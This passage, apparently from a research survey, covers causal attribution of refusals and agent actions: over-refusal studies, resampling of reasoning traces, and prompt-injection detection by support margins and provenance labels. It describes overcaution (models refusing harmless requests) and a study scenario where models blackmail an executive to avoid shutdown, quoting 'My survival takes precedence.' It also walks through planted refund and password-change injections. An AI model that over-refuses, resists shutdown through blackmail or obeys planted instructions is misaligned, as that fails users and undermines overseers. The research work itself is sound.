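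A word's effect also depends on the request around it. Zhang and colleagues added each of 71,583 words to the end of two sets of harmless requests, one that Qwen3.5-4B usually refused and one that it almost always answered. They ranked the words by how much they shifted the model's internal state, and the rankings for the two sets had a correlation of only 0.32. "Bomb" was at the 97th percentile for the usually refused requests and the 70th for the others. A fixed list of alarming words is therefore not a reliable way to explain a particular refusal.

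### Ordinary wording learned from harmful examples

Safety training can also attach refusal to wording that isn't alarming. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training request once the harmful intent is removed. For example, a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet becomes a question about how to retrieve them legally. Phrases like "Can you help me" can also be triggers.

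The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the triggers, then wrote three increasingly loose paraphrases of each. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model that rarely refused anything, either on refusals alone or on refusals mixed with ordinary answers. The table gives the percentage of these harmless requests that the model refused, using keywords to identify refusals.

| Request | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals and ordinary answers |
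|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| Looser paraphrase | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Loosest paraphrase | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The last column is the most informative because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. The fall from 71.4% to 45.4% suggests that closeness to the training examples matters, though the loosest paraphrases are also shorter and vaguer. Xue and colleagues also found that, in a Llama 2 model, refused harmless requests had internal states more similar to those of the triggers than answered requests did.

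Their other results show that triggers can't fully explain the refusals. When its training data included about 22,000 ordinary examples, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which have little in common with stolen documents. When Xue and colleagues replaced the ordinary examples with 248 harmless ones built from the triggers, that rate fell to 1%, and refusals on Koala, a set of general requests, fell from 57% to 21%. Helpful answers to harmless requests that resembled harmful ones evidently taught the model a distinction that the larger set had not, although the two sets also differed in size and style.

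Lu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by estimating how much a training step on one prompt would affect the model's output for another. The estimated effect between toxic prompts and harmless prompts that looked toxic was high throughout training. They also trained models to separate the two kinds of prompt internally before safety training. This raised the share of harmless requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered on OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, from 34% to 71%, with almost no change in its safety score.

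### Do the two kinds of refusal share an internal state?

If a model over-refuses because it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, its internal states should be similar when it refuses either kind. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using harmless tasks that contained sensitive text, such as a request to translate an alarming sentence. The main comparison used 48 over-refusals, 75 refusals of harmful requests and 157 answered requests.

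A direction for each of the two kinds of refusal was calculated in the same way as a steering vector, with answered requests as the comparison. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17, where 0 would mean no overlap. The model's internal representations of over-refused requests also stayed close to those of answered requests for the same task, such as translation, instead of gathering in a single region for refusals.

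The task also affected how often the model refused. In a larger set of prompts with twelve tasks, the model wrongly refused 18 of 49 translation requests and 12 of 186 requests to draft a message, but only 1 of 186 requests to shuffle a sentence's words.

Maskey and colleagues then calculated a separate refusal direction for each task and asked how much of each set of directions a single direction could capture.

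| Model | Over-refusals | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

The contrast is strong only in Llama. On this larger set, the similarity between the two kinds of refusal was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma, so the answer depends on the model and the prompts. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds from the first layer of Llama, but the texts came from different datasets, so the classifier may have picked up differences in wording.

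In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also found partial overlap. They calculated directions for eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. The over-refusal direction had a similarity of 0.63 to one for safety refusals and −0.06 to one for requests that were missing information. Yet adding any of the eleven strongly enough made the model refuse nearly all harmless requests. The refusals differed mainly in their wording. For example, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the over-refusal direction produced warnings about safety or the law. Because all eleven directions can produce refusals, a successful steering experiment doesn't show which kind of refusal occurred in a particular run.

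Researchers have had less success finding the components responsible. When Maskey and colleagues patched one attention head at a time from answered prompts into refused ones, the most effective heads reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals. The cause may be spread over many components. Zhang and colleagues found that in Qwen3.5-4B, attention from the end of the prompt to a harmful word was no stronger than to a neutral one. Feed-forward blocks, mostly in the later layers, contributed 73% of the shift towards refusal.

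A model's state can also represent harm separately from refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of only 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model. A model could therefore refuse a harmless request because it falsely registers harm, or because its refusal signal rises without a harm signal. To tell which happened in a given case, an auditor could replace the word suspected of triggering the refusal and measure how both signals and the answer change.

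## Which earlier step or thought settled the action?

An agent often settles on an action some time before taking it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives an example in which a customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The harmful action appears in the log at the tool call, but the agent had decided on it one step earlier. Asking a language model to read the log and name the responsible step works badly, and Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on the Who&When benchmark.

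Resampling is a more direct test. The investigator keeps the run up to a chosen point, lets the agent generate everything after it again, and repeats this many times to obtain a distribution of outcomes. Comparing the distributions from two points shows how much the steps between them changed the odds. Suppose that reruns of the refund agent gave these invented results:

| The agent starts again just before | Reruns that end in a refund |
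|---|---|
| The order lookup | 60% |
| The decision | 60% |
| The refund call | 100% |
| The confirmation | 100% |

Keeping the lookup doesn't change the odds, keeping the decision raises them to 100%, and keeping the call has no further effect. With 100 reruns from each point, the 60% figures have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so detecting smaller effects takes more reruns. The tools and databases must also start from the same state each time.

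The comparison has to be between outcomes, because the actions in the two runs soon differ. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web-browsing agent's first action and let the agent continue. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time.

### Which sentences matter in written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator can resample from any sentence of it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard mathematics problems. They generated 100 continuations, or rollouts, from the start of every sentence.

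A rollout that begins just before a sentence may simply reproduce that sentence in other words, which reveals little about its importance. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the rollouts in which the replacement had a clearly different meaning, as measured by the similarity of the two sentences' embeddings. If $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ its replacement, $A$ the final answer with the original in place and $A'$ the answer after resampling, then

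$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It is never negative, so a high score doesn't show whether the sentence made an answer more or less likely.

Earlier researchers often interrupted the model after a sentence and forced it to answer at once. This favours the sentences that carry out a calculation over those that led the model to attempt it. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. The share of rollouts reaching the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply. Forcing an answer right after that sentence misses its role, because the model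 hasn't yet done the conversion. Across the ten problems, calculations scored highest with forced answers, while plans and expressions of doubt scored highest with resampling.

The method takes a lot of computation, about 14,400 rollouts to resample every sentence of an average solution (144 sentences). *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that resampling is less local than masking a sentence, because it regenerates all the later reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully deal with overdetermination or with models correcting their own errors. If a model drops an idea and then brings it back two sentences later, the original sentence will seem unimportant even if the idea was decisive.

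### Does a stated motive cause the action?

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) extended the method to handle returning ideas and used it to test whether a model's stated reason for an action had caused it. They adapted a scenario from Anthropic research in which a model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. Alex learns from the messages that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him.

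The researchers collected 20 reasoning traces that led to blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model sorted the responses into six categories, ranging from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence of the reasoning by its function. These functions included assessing the situation, identifying leverage over Kyle, making plans and stating a wish to survive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

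To measure how firmly an idea is rooted in the reasoning, Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to remove it:

1. Generate a new continuation from the sentence's position.
2. Find the sentence in it that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the two are similar enough, count one round and repeat the procedure from the new sentence's position.
4. Stop when no sentence in the continuation is similar enough, or after a maximum number of rounds.

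The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. The same procedure yields rollouts from which the idea is completely absent, and these allow a stricter measure of importance:

$$\mathrm{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\ \text{for all } j\ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

In all four models, statements of self-preservation were the least resilient category, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. Removing them completely also had almost no effect on the response. The KL divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points for an outcome that happens half the time. Planning sentences had larger effects, for example one proposing an email to Kyle that made clear his affair would come out. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had shown little difference between the categories, presumably because the models could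 bring back the removed idea.

The self-preservation category had very little effect, even though it could include plans. The labelling model had instructions to label any plan that emphasised survival as self-preservation rather than planning.

The experiment is evidence that the sentences about self-preservation didn't cause the blackmail, but it doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive. Every rollout still began with emails announcing that the company would wipe Alex, and a model could act to prevent this without writing that it wanted to survive. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and point out that they measured only text. The importance of plans is also only limited help in explaining the choice. A plan to blackmail Kyle is already close to the decision to do so, and it doesn't explain why the model preferred that plan to a professional appeal.

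The finding is also limited to models from 2025. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated a blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage scenario, the models took no harmful action in any of the 16 test conditions. If a model never blackmails anyone, an investigator can't measure which sentences lead it to do so.

### Inserting sentences from elsewhere

Inserting a handwritten sentence into the reasoning and checking whether the action changes takes less computation than resampling. Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives, all of which might discourage blackmail. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning at a different point or in a different run. For resampling, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the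 chosen position and picked those with the intended meaning.

Inserting sentences from elsewhere barely changed the rate of blackmail. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The table gives the percentage of insertions after which the model continued its previous line of thought.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
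|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
| Same model, another context | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

When researchers insert a sentence that the model would not have written at that point, the model often ignores it or quickly overrides it. In one trace, the model had noted that only Kyle could start the wipe. The researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this," and the model went on discussing Kyle's keycard. An auditor who saw only this test might conclude that doubt doesn't influence the model.

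Mathematics was an exception, where the model ignored handwritten sentences least often, perhaps because a mathematical correction depends less on the surrounding text. Resampling may also work better partly because of what the resampled sentences say, rather than how natural they sound. A resampled doubt such as "However, that's speculative" refers to the model's latest idea, while a stock phrase isn't tied to any particular idea.

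Replacing a longer stretch of reasoning has a larger effect on a model's action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different action. The agent then gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the prompt. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to avoid moving a locked file. Qwen3-8B never moved the file with its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 of 114 cases when given reasoning from a version of the task in which the file was unlocked. Written reasoning can therefore cause an action, even if one particular sentence in it does not.

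### A hint that the reasoning never mentions

A model's reasoning can also reflect the influence of something it doesn't mention. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a reasoning trace that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor.

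They then moved the first sentence of the trace into a prompt that contained the question but no hint, and sampled 100 answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. This resembles activation patching, with text in place of internal states. Because the new prompt has no hint, any remaining influence of the hint must come through the moved sentences.

The more of the trace Macar and colleagues moved, the more often the model gave the suggested answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any single sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which often signals that a model is about to reconsider, appeared 30% less often with a hint. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". An auditor looking for one false sentence in such a trace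 might find nothing wrong. However, the researchers selected traces in which the hint had worked, and they cite earlier work in which hints failed to change the answer more than 80% of the time.

Individual sentences also influenced Qwen3-8B's decisions about whether to interview applicants for an IT job. The researchers kept each résumé the same but varied the name to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. They resampled from each sentence of the reasoning and measured how much it changed the chance of an interview. On one résumé, the sentence "But the question is whether to interview" raised the chance by 4.9 percentage points. On another, a sentence noting that the applicant was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

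The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it. It plays the same role in text as the refund agent's tool call.

Names associated with Black women and with white men led to somewhat different sentences, and sentences more common for one group tended to favour that group's outcome. In a separate regression, the sentences accounted on average for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the two groups. The relationship was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

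### When does an agent commit itself?

Several experiments have tried to find when a choice becomes fixed, and their results seem to conflict. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. They found that models often move from short-lived guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. The later steps don't change the answer's probability.

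For tool calls, the choice may be detectable even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal state to predict whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering that state reversed between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the benchmark. The reasoning that followed often justified the reversed choice. But even when the initial state strongly favours a call, the model can still decide against it later.

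Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much remains open. They studied prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has planted in something the agent reads. The researchers replayed simulated banking, travel and office tasks up to the point where the agent read the planted instruction. They then let each agent finish the task four or eight times from there. If $p(s)$ is the share of reruns from starting point $s$ in which the agent obeys the attacker, and $\bar y$ is the overall share, then the proportion of the variation already fixed at the time of reading is

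$$V=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}$$

$V$ is 1 if the agent always obeys from half the starting points and never from the others, and 0 if it obeys half the time from every starting point.

For Qwen3-8B, $V$ was 0.91 without visible reasoning and 0.62 with it, so reasoning left more of the outcome undecided after the agent had read the instruction. Reasoning also reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 42% to 32%. But it raised the success rate from 6% to 51% for a small Nemotron model and from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For SmolLM3-3B, $V$ was only 0.25 with or without reasoning.

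To see how the rest of the outcome became fixed, Jia and colleagues took banking tasks on which Qwen3-8B sometimes obeyed and sometimes didn't, cut its reasoning at several points, and generated four continuations from each. The first 30% of the reasoning fixed 0.36 of the variation that had remained open, the first half fixed 0.55, and the first 70% fixed 0.62. These figures are averages over many runs, so they are consistent with the sudden commitment that Scalena and colleagues observed. The average would rise gradually even if each run committed in a single step, as long as that step came at different points in different runs.

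Resampling can also reveal a commitment that is missing from the text. In one run, the planted instruction told the agent to change the password of a bank account. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had written only that it was looking for last month's bill and that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. Yet the original run and all four continuations changed the password. Six language models that read this half of the reasoning estimated the risk as near zero.

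A single rerun does not reliably show which earlier step or thought settled the action, because the outcome can vary between runs from the same starting point. When agents used visible reasoning, two such runs had the same outcome 65% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and task.

### Redoing the steps of a whole run

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, applies the same idea to complete agent runs, including tool calls and their results. The user supplies a function that scores the outcome, for example 1 for an improper refund and 0 otherwise. The investigator can then intervene at any step in five ways:

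- let the agent choose its action again
- force a particular action
- replace a tool's result
- edit the history the agent reads
- replace the model from that step onwards.

After each intervention, the agent continues by itself, and the investigator repeats the process to estimate the probability of a bad outcome. Shah bases attribution scores on letting the agent choose again, because this changes only the random draw. A step's effect is the difference between the recorded outcome and the average outcome after the agent redoes that step.

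We can't rank these effects by size alone, because redoing an early step also redoes all the later ones. In the invented refund figures, starting again before the lookup prevents 40% of the refunds, the same share as starting again before the decision. The lookup did nothing to bring about the refund, and it gets an effect of 40 points only because the agent has to make the decision again.

Shah chooses the last step where redoing it still changes the outcome, and calls this the point of commitment. More exactly, it is the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. In the refund example this is the decision, since redoing the call or the confirmation never prevents the refund.

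The rule's result depends awkwardly on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent reconsiders just before the refund call in 2% of cases. In 20 reruns, an investigator would probably see no such case and choose the decision as the point of commitment. In 1,000 reruns, about 20 would avoid the refund, the interval would exclude zero, and the investigator would choose the call instead. The rule identifies the last real opportunity to avoid the outcome, which can differ from the step that did most to bring it about.

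Resampling also fails if the agent makes the same mistake every time. If it decided on a refund whenever it read the planted instruction, all the reruns would end in a refund and every step would have a measured effect of zero. An investigator would then need a different intervention, such as deleting the instruction from the history.

### Two steps that fail together

Some failures need two mistakes. Shah simulated a three-step run that ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong. The expected total effect is 0.91, which Shah gives as $1-q^2$. This corresponds to $q=0.3$, where $q$ is the chance that either step goes wrong again when it is redone. If the two steps are independent, the chance that both go wrong again when both are redone is $q^2=0.09$.

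| Steps kept as recorded | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| One of the two | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

Redoing the earlier step also redoes the later one, so the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redoing only the later step lowers the rate to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, well above the total effect of 0.91. The last-step rule would select only the later step, even though the failure required both steps.

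Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over all orders of adding the steps, share the effect equally. Each of the two steps gets

$$\tfrac12(0.3-0.09)+\tfrac12(1-0.3)=0.455$$

and the third step gets zero. Shah's sampling procedure estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, so it recovered the planted answer closely.

Shah's numerical validation uses only simulated models like this one, whose causes are known in advance. These tests show that the estimators work when their assumptions hold, but they don't measure how often the estimators find the right step in a real agent's run. The agent demonstrations use mock tools, and the method doesn't cover tools with real side effects. Shapley values also pose a problem in real runs, because the calculation sometimes keeps a later step as recorded while redoing an earlier one, so the agent might issue a refund for an order it never looked up.

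Testing every combination of steps soon takes too many runs. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) limits the search to single steps and pairs of steps from different agents in a team, where neither step influences the other and both feed into some later step. Including these pairs lets the search find failures that no single correction can repair, provided the record of which steps influenced which is complete.

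### What a successful repair shows

Instead of letting the agent choose again, an investigator can replace a step with a better one. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, do this for failed runs. For each step $s_i$, a language model proposes three corrected versions, and the method works out what would have followed from each. The step's "causal responsibility score" is 1 if any of the three leads to success and 0 otherwise:

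$$\mathrm{CRS}(s_i)=\max_{k\in\{1,2,3\}}\mathbf 1\big[\text{success after replacing } s_i \text{ with } s_i'^{(k)}\big]$$

Across four benchmarks covering school mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. It executed the altered steps only for programming. On the other three benchmarks, a language model predicted or graded the outcome. People who checked a sample of the repairs on the two browsing benchmarks agreed with 91% and 86% of those they could judge.

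A score of 1 shows that a repair exists at that step, but not that the step caused the failure. Suppose an agent makes an arithmetic error in its second step and copies the wrong figure into its fifth. Correcting the figure in either step could produce a correct answer, although the mistake began in the second. A score of 0 doesn't rule out a step as the cause either, because a fourth proposal might have worked.

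The proposals also contain information that the agent lacked. The prompt for the model that writes them includes how the run failed and the correct answer, with an instruction not to use that answer directly. Removing the correct answer lowered the proposals' success rate on the web-search benchmark from 63% to 41%, but made little difference in mathematics and slightly improved results in programming. A repair that depends on this information is weak evidence of what the agent could have done at that step.

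Bonagiri and colleagues also report the "precision" of their scores, but they count a step as correctly identified if one of the proposed corrections leads to success. The step got its score by meeting that same condition, so the figure isn't an independent test of causation. A method can also repair a run without locating a cause. On the programming benchmark, a simpler method that asked the model to criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow.

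An agent may also succeed on a second attempt without any correction. *MASIF* (2026) reports that replaying failed runs from an intermediate point without changing anything rescued 42.1% of them in one team of agents working on mathematics. The rate was much lower in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 536 failures by teams of agents on web tasks. Restarting the whole task repaired at most 6.9% of them within three attempts, while one targeted correction mid-run repaired 20.15%.

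In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measure how much correcting one action improves an agent's success rate beyond its chance of recovering by itself. They replace the action and let the agent finish five times, then replay the original action at the same step and let it finish another five times. They then subtract the second success rate from the first. In their tests on 62 failures in simulated office work, replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. The best of 13 language models proposed corrections that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over replaying the original actions at the same steps.

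Even with this control, more than one step can qualify. In one failed run, an agent handling a claim for late deliveries sent the customer an incomplete email or none at all. Several models proposed sending a corrected email at step 43. With that change, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five when it repeated its original action. Two other models proposed looking up a particular order at step 34, and the agent then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none without the lookup. Another model proposed a different refund at step 42, and the agent then failed in all five continuations, compared with three successes in five with the original refund.

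Canale and Soulis state that correcting a step can repair a run even if that step is not the root cause. They imagine an agent that fails to read the company's policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy would repair the run, and so would correcting the refund amount at step 40.

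## Does influence on an action show whether the action was authorised?

Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent looks the number up with a banking tool and makes the transfer. The lookup influenced the action, because the agent needed the account number to make the transfer, but the user chose the recipient. Now suppose an attacker has planted an instruction to pay Mallory in the text the tool returns, and the agent pays Mallory. A tool result influenced this action too, but the user never authorised the payment.

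*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses these two transfers to separate what drove an action from what the user authorised. Attribution methods address only what drove it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as authorised if policy, delegation or consent allows it. The paper recommends keeping one graph of who passed authority to whom and another of where information came from. For the harmless transfer, the first graph would trace the agent's authority to the user, and the second would trace the account number to the bank's records.

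The toy refund agent shows why no attribution score can determine whether an action was authorised. Suppose the company's rules allow the complaint and the policy note to count towards a refund, but not the memory of past praise. At a threshold of 5, the memory and the policy note have the same leave-one-out score, Shapley value and degree of responsibility, although the rules allow only the policy note to count. The company could reverse its rules without changing the agent's behaviour, so the scores would stay the same.

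Strong influence from the user doesn't show that an action was authorised either. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may request something the operator prohibits. If a customer talks an agent into a refund the operator forbids, the customer's message may be the main influence on the agent's action.

### The support margin

Influence is still useful for detecting attacks, because a planted instruction has to influence the agent to succeed. The safeguard in *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) relies on the expectation that the user's request supports a harmless action more strongly than any outside text does, but that in a successful attack the planted text supports the action more strongly than the request does.

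They measure support by leave-one-out. If $a$ is the action the agent proposes, $C$ is the context and $X$ is one part of it, the support from $X$ is

$$\bar\Delta_X=\frac{\log p(a\mid C)-\log p(a\mid C\setminus X)}{|a|}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the action. Dividing by the length makes long and short tool calls comparable. The support margin compares the user's request $U$ with the most influential piece of outside text $S$, such as a tool result:

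$$m=\bar\Delta_U-\max_S\bar\Delta_S$$

The support margin compares two sources of support for the same action, unlike the margin between two tools. A lower value more strongly suggests an attack. With a cut-off of zero, the safeguard flags any action that a piece of outside text supports more than the user's request does.

In an invented example, a user asks for a transfer to Alice and gives her account number. The request's support for the transfer is 0.9 and the most influential tool result's is 0.2, so the margin is 0.7. If the user leaves the number out and the agent looks it up, the request's support might be 0.5 and the lookup's 0.9. The margin is then −0.4, and the safeguard flags the same transfer.

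### Moving one value from the user to a tool

Ahad and colleagues first checked whether harmless tasks have this structure by examining 29 consequential decisions from 25 benchmark tasks. The user's request provided the dominant support in 75.0% of the decisions where the user had specified the necessary value, and in 16.7% of those where the agent had to find it. Because there were so few decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 16 to 94 percentage points.

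Those tasks also differed in other ways, so the researchers constructed 24 matched cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding a participant to a calendar event and adding a user to Slack, a workplace messaging service. In one version of each case, the user stated a necessary value. In the other, a legitimate tool returned the same value. The user's permission, the exact action and its intended effect were the same in both versions.

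They also compared the authorised action with an unauthorised one of the same type, such as a transfer to Mallory instead of Alice. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B calculated the support.

| Measurement | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the margin when the value moves from user to tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Cases in which this move lowered the margin | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average margin of the unauthorised action, relative to the authorised action with a tool-supplied value | −0.53 | −0.46 |
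| Cases in which the unauthorised action had the lower margin | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases in which the harmless move shifted the margin further than the loss of authorisation | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The harmless move made every case look more like an attack, and on average it shifted the margin further than making the action unauthorised did. For Llama, support from the user fell by 0.43 and support from the tool rose by 0.75, a total change of 1.18. Nearly all of the change came from the value that had moved (99.7% for Llama and 96.4% for Gemma), so the measure correctly reflected the information's new source of influence. With a cut-off of zero, the move changed the classification in 20 cases for Llama and 18 for Gemma, always from allowed to flagged.

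The margin contains some information about attacks, since the unauthorised actions had lower margins on average. But a large drop can occur either when the agent does something the user didn't want or when it looks up an account number.

These 24 cases isolate one change and don't measure how often it causes false alarms in practice. The researchers also supplied the unauthorised actions for scoring, rather than using ones the models had chosen. Kim and colleagues' code wasn't available, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt the measure from the published description. A false alarm doesn't necessarily stop a transfer, because CausalArmor responds to a flag by having another model remove instructions from the suspicious text while keeping the facts. In a separate check on 26 harmless decisions, the rebuilt version triggered this step 18 times, adding an average of about 2.4 seconds.

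### Separate labels for the tool and each argument

One tool call can contain both authorised and unauthorised choices. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to email a contract to Alice. Its context includes a current directory entry and an old memory with a different recipient. The old memory doesn't conflict with the decision to send an email, but it conflicts with the directory entry over the recipient. It therefore needs one label for the decision to send and another for the choice of recipient.

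Liao and colleagues built 450 tasks, writing 250 themselves and adapting the rest from two existing benchmarks. Each task has eight removable pieces of evidence and three targets (the tool and two of its arguments). For each target, they labelled a piece of evidence valid if the rules allow it to determine the target and it supports the correct value, and invalid if the rules don't allow this and it suggests a competing value. They labelled most other evidence neutral. Invalid evidence needn't be false or malicious, and many invalid pieces were leftovers such as another customer's record.

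In the main test, the researchers added a statement to the context and changed only the label on its source. In one task, the correct tool was the one for exchanging items. The supporting statement read "C3100 requests an item exchange", and the competing one read "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items". Each statement was labelled trusted and current in one version, and untrusted and external in another. The prompt also stated which kinds of source could authorise an action.

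The first two columns of figures below give the percentage of targets each model got wrong. The last two give the percentage for which changing the source label changed the model's choice.

| Model | Wrong with no added statement | Wrong with an untrusted competing statement | Choice changed, supporting statement | Choice changed, competing statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
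| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5 | 28.1 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| All | 6.7 | 9.5 | 1.7 | 5.4 |

Changing the label altered 5.4% of choices when the statement competed with the correct answer and 1.7% when the statement supported it. Llama and DeepSeek account for most of this gap. An agent that followed only trusted sources would also change its choice when the label changed, so the 5.4% isn't a failure rate. Relabelling a competing statement as untrusted changed 4.0% of the answers from wrong to correct and 1.2% from correct to wrong. But a trusted statement could be a good reason to depart from the original answer, so some answers counted as wrong before the relabelling may have been reasonable.

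The rise in errors from 6.7% to 9.5% is more direct evidence of unauthorised influence. In the four models for which the researchers calculated the log-odds of the correct answer, an untrusted competing statement also lowered them by an average of 1.10, compared with 2.08 for a trusted one. Labelling the source as untrusted therefore reduced the statement's effect by only about half. The label was a line of text, however, so the test doesn't show whether a model would respond in the same way to content that came from a web page or a memory store.

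### When the permitted evidence is missing

A correct action can hide a dependence on evidence that should have had no say. If the directory gives Alice's current address, an old address in memory may have no visible effect until the directory lookup fails. Liao and colleagues tested for this by comparing three contexts:

- the full context, with all eight pieces of evidence
- a mixed context, without one piece of valid evidence
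- a clean context, without that piece or any of the invalid evidence.

In one task, the user authorised two bags for a flight, but an old preference in memory was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two bags with the full context and four when the researchers removed the authorisation. When they also removed the old preference, it chose two again.

This pattern of right, wrong and right again occurred in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons on four models (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 3.0%), with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 4.1%. The pattern links the error to the invalid evidence as a whole, but the test doesn't identify which piece was responsible, because the clean context leaves out all of them.

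The 2.4% also includes changes in only one direction. With Qwen3-4B, removing a piece of valid evidence raised the error rate from about 3% to about 27%, and removing the invalid evidence as well left the rate almost unchanged. Removing the invalid evidence must therefore have made about as many answers wrong as it corrected. Some of the reduced contexts may not have contained enough information to determine the right answer. The test shows that unauthorised evidence can determine the answer when permitted evidence is missing, but it's a poor measure of how much harm this does overall.

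### Interactions across 256 subsets

Liao and colleagues scored every target under all 256 subsets of the eight pieces of evidence and calculated Harsanyi interactions from these scores. For each target, they kept the 50 strongest effects involving up to three pieces and measured how much of the total strength belonged to invalid evidence. They shuffled the labels 500 times to estimate how much would belong to it by chance.

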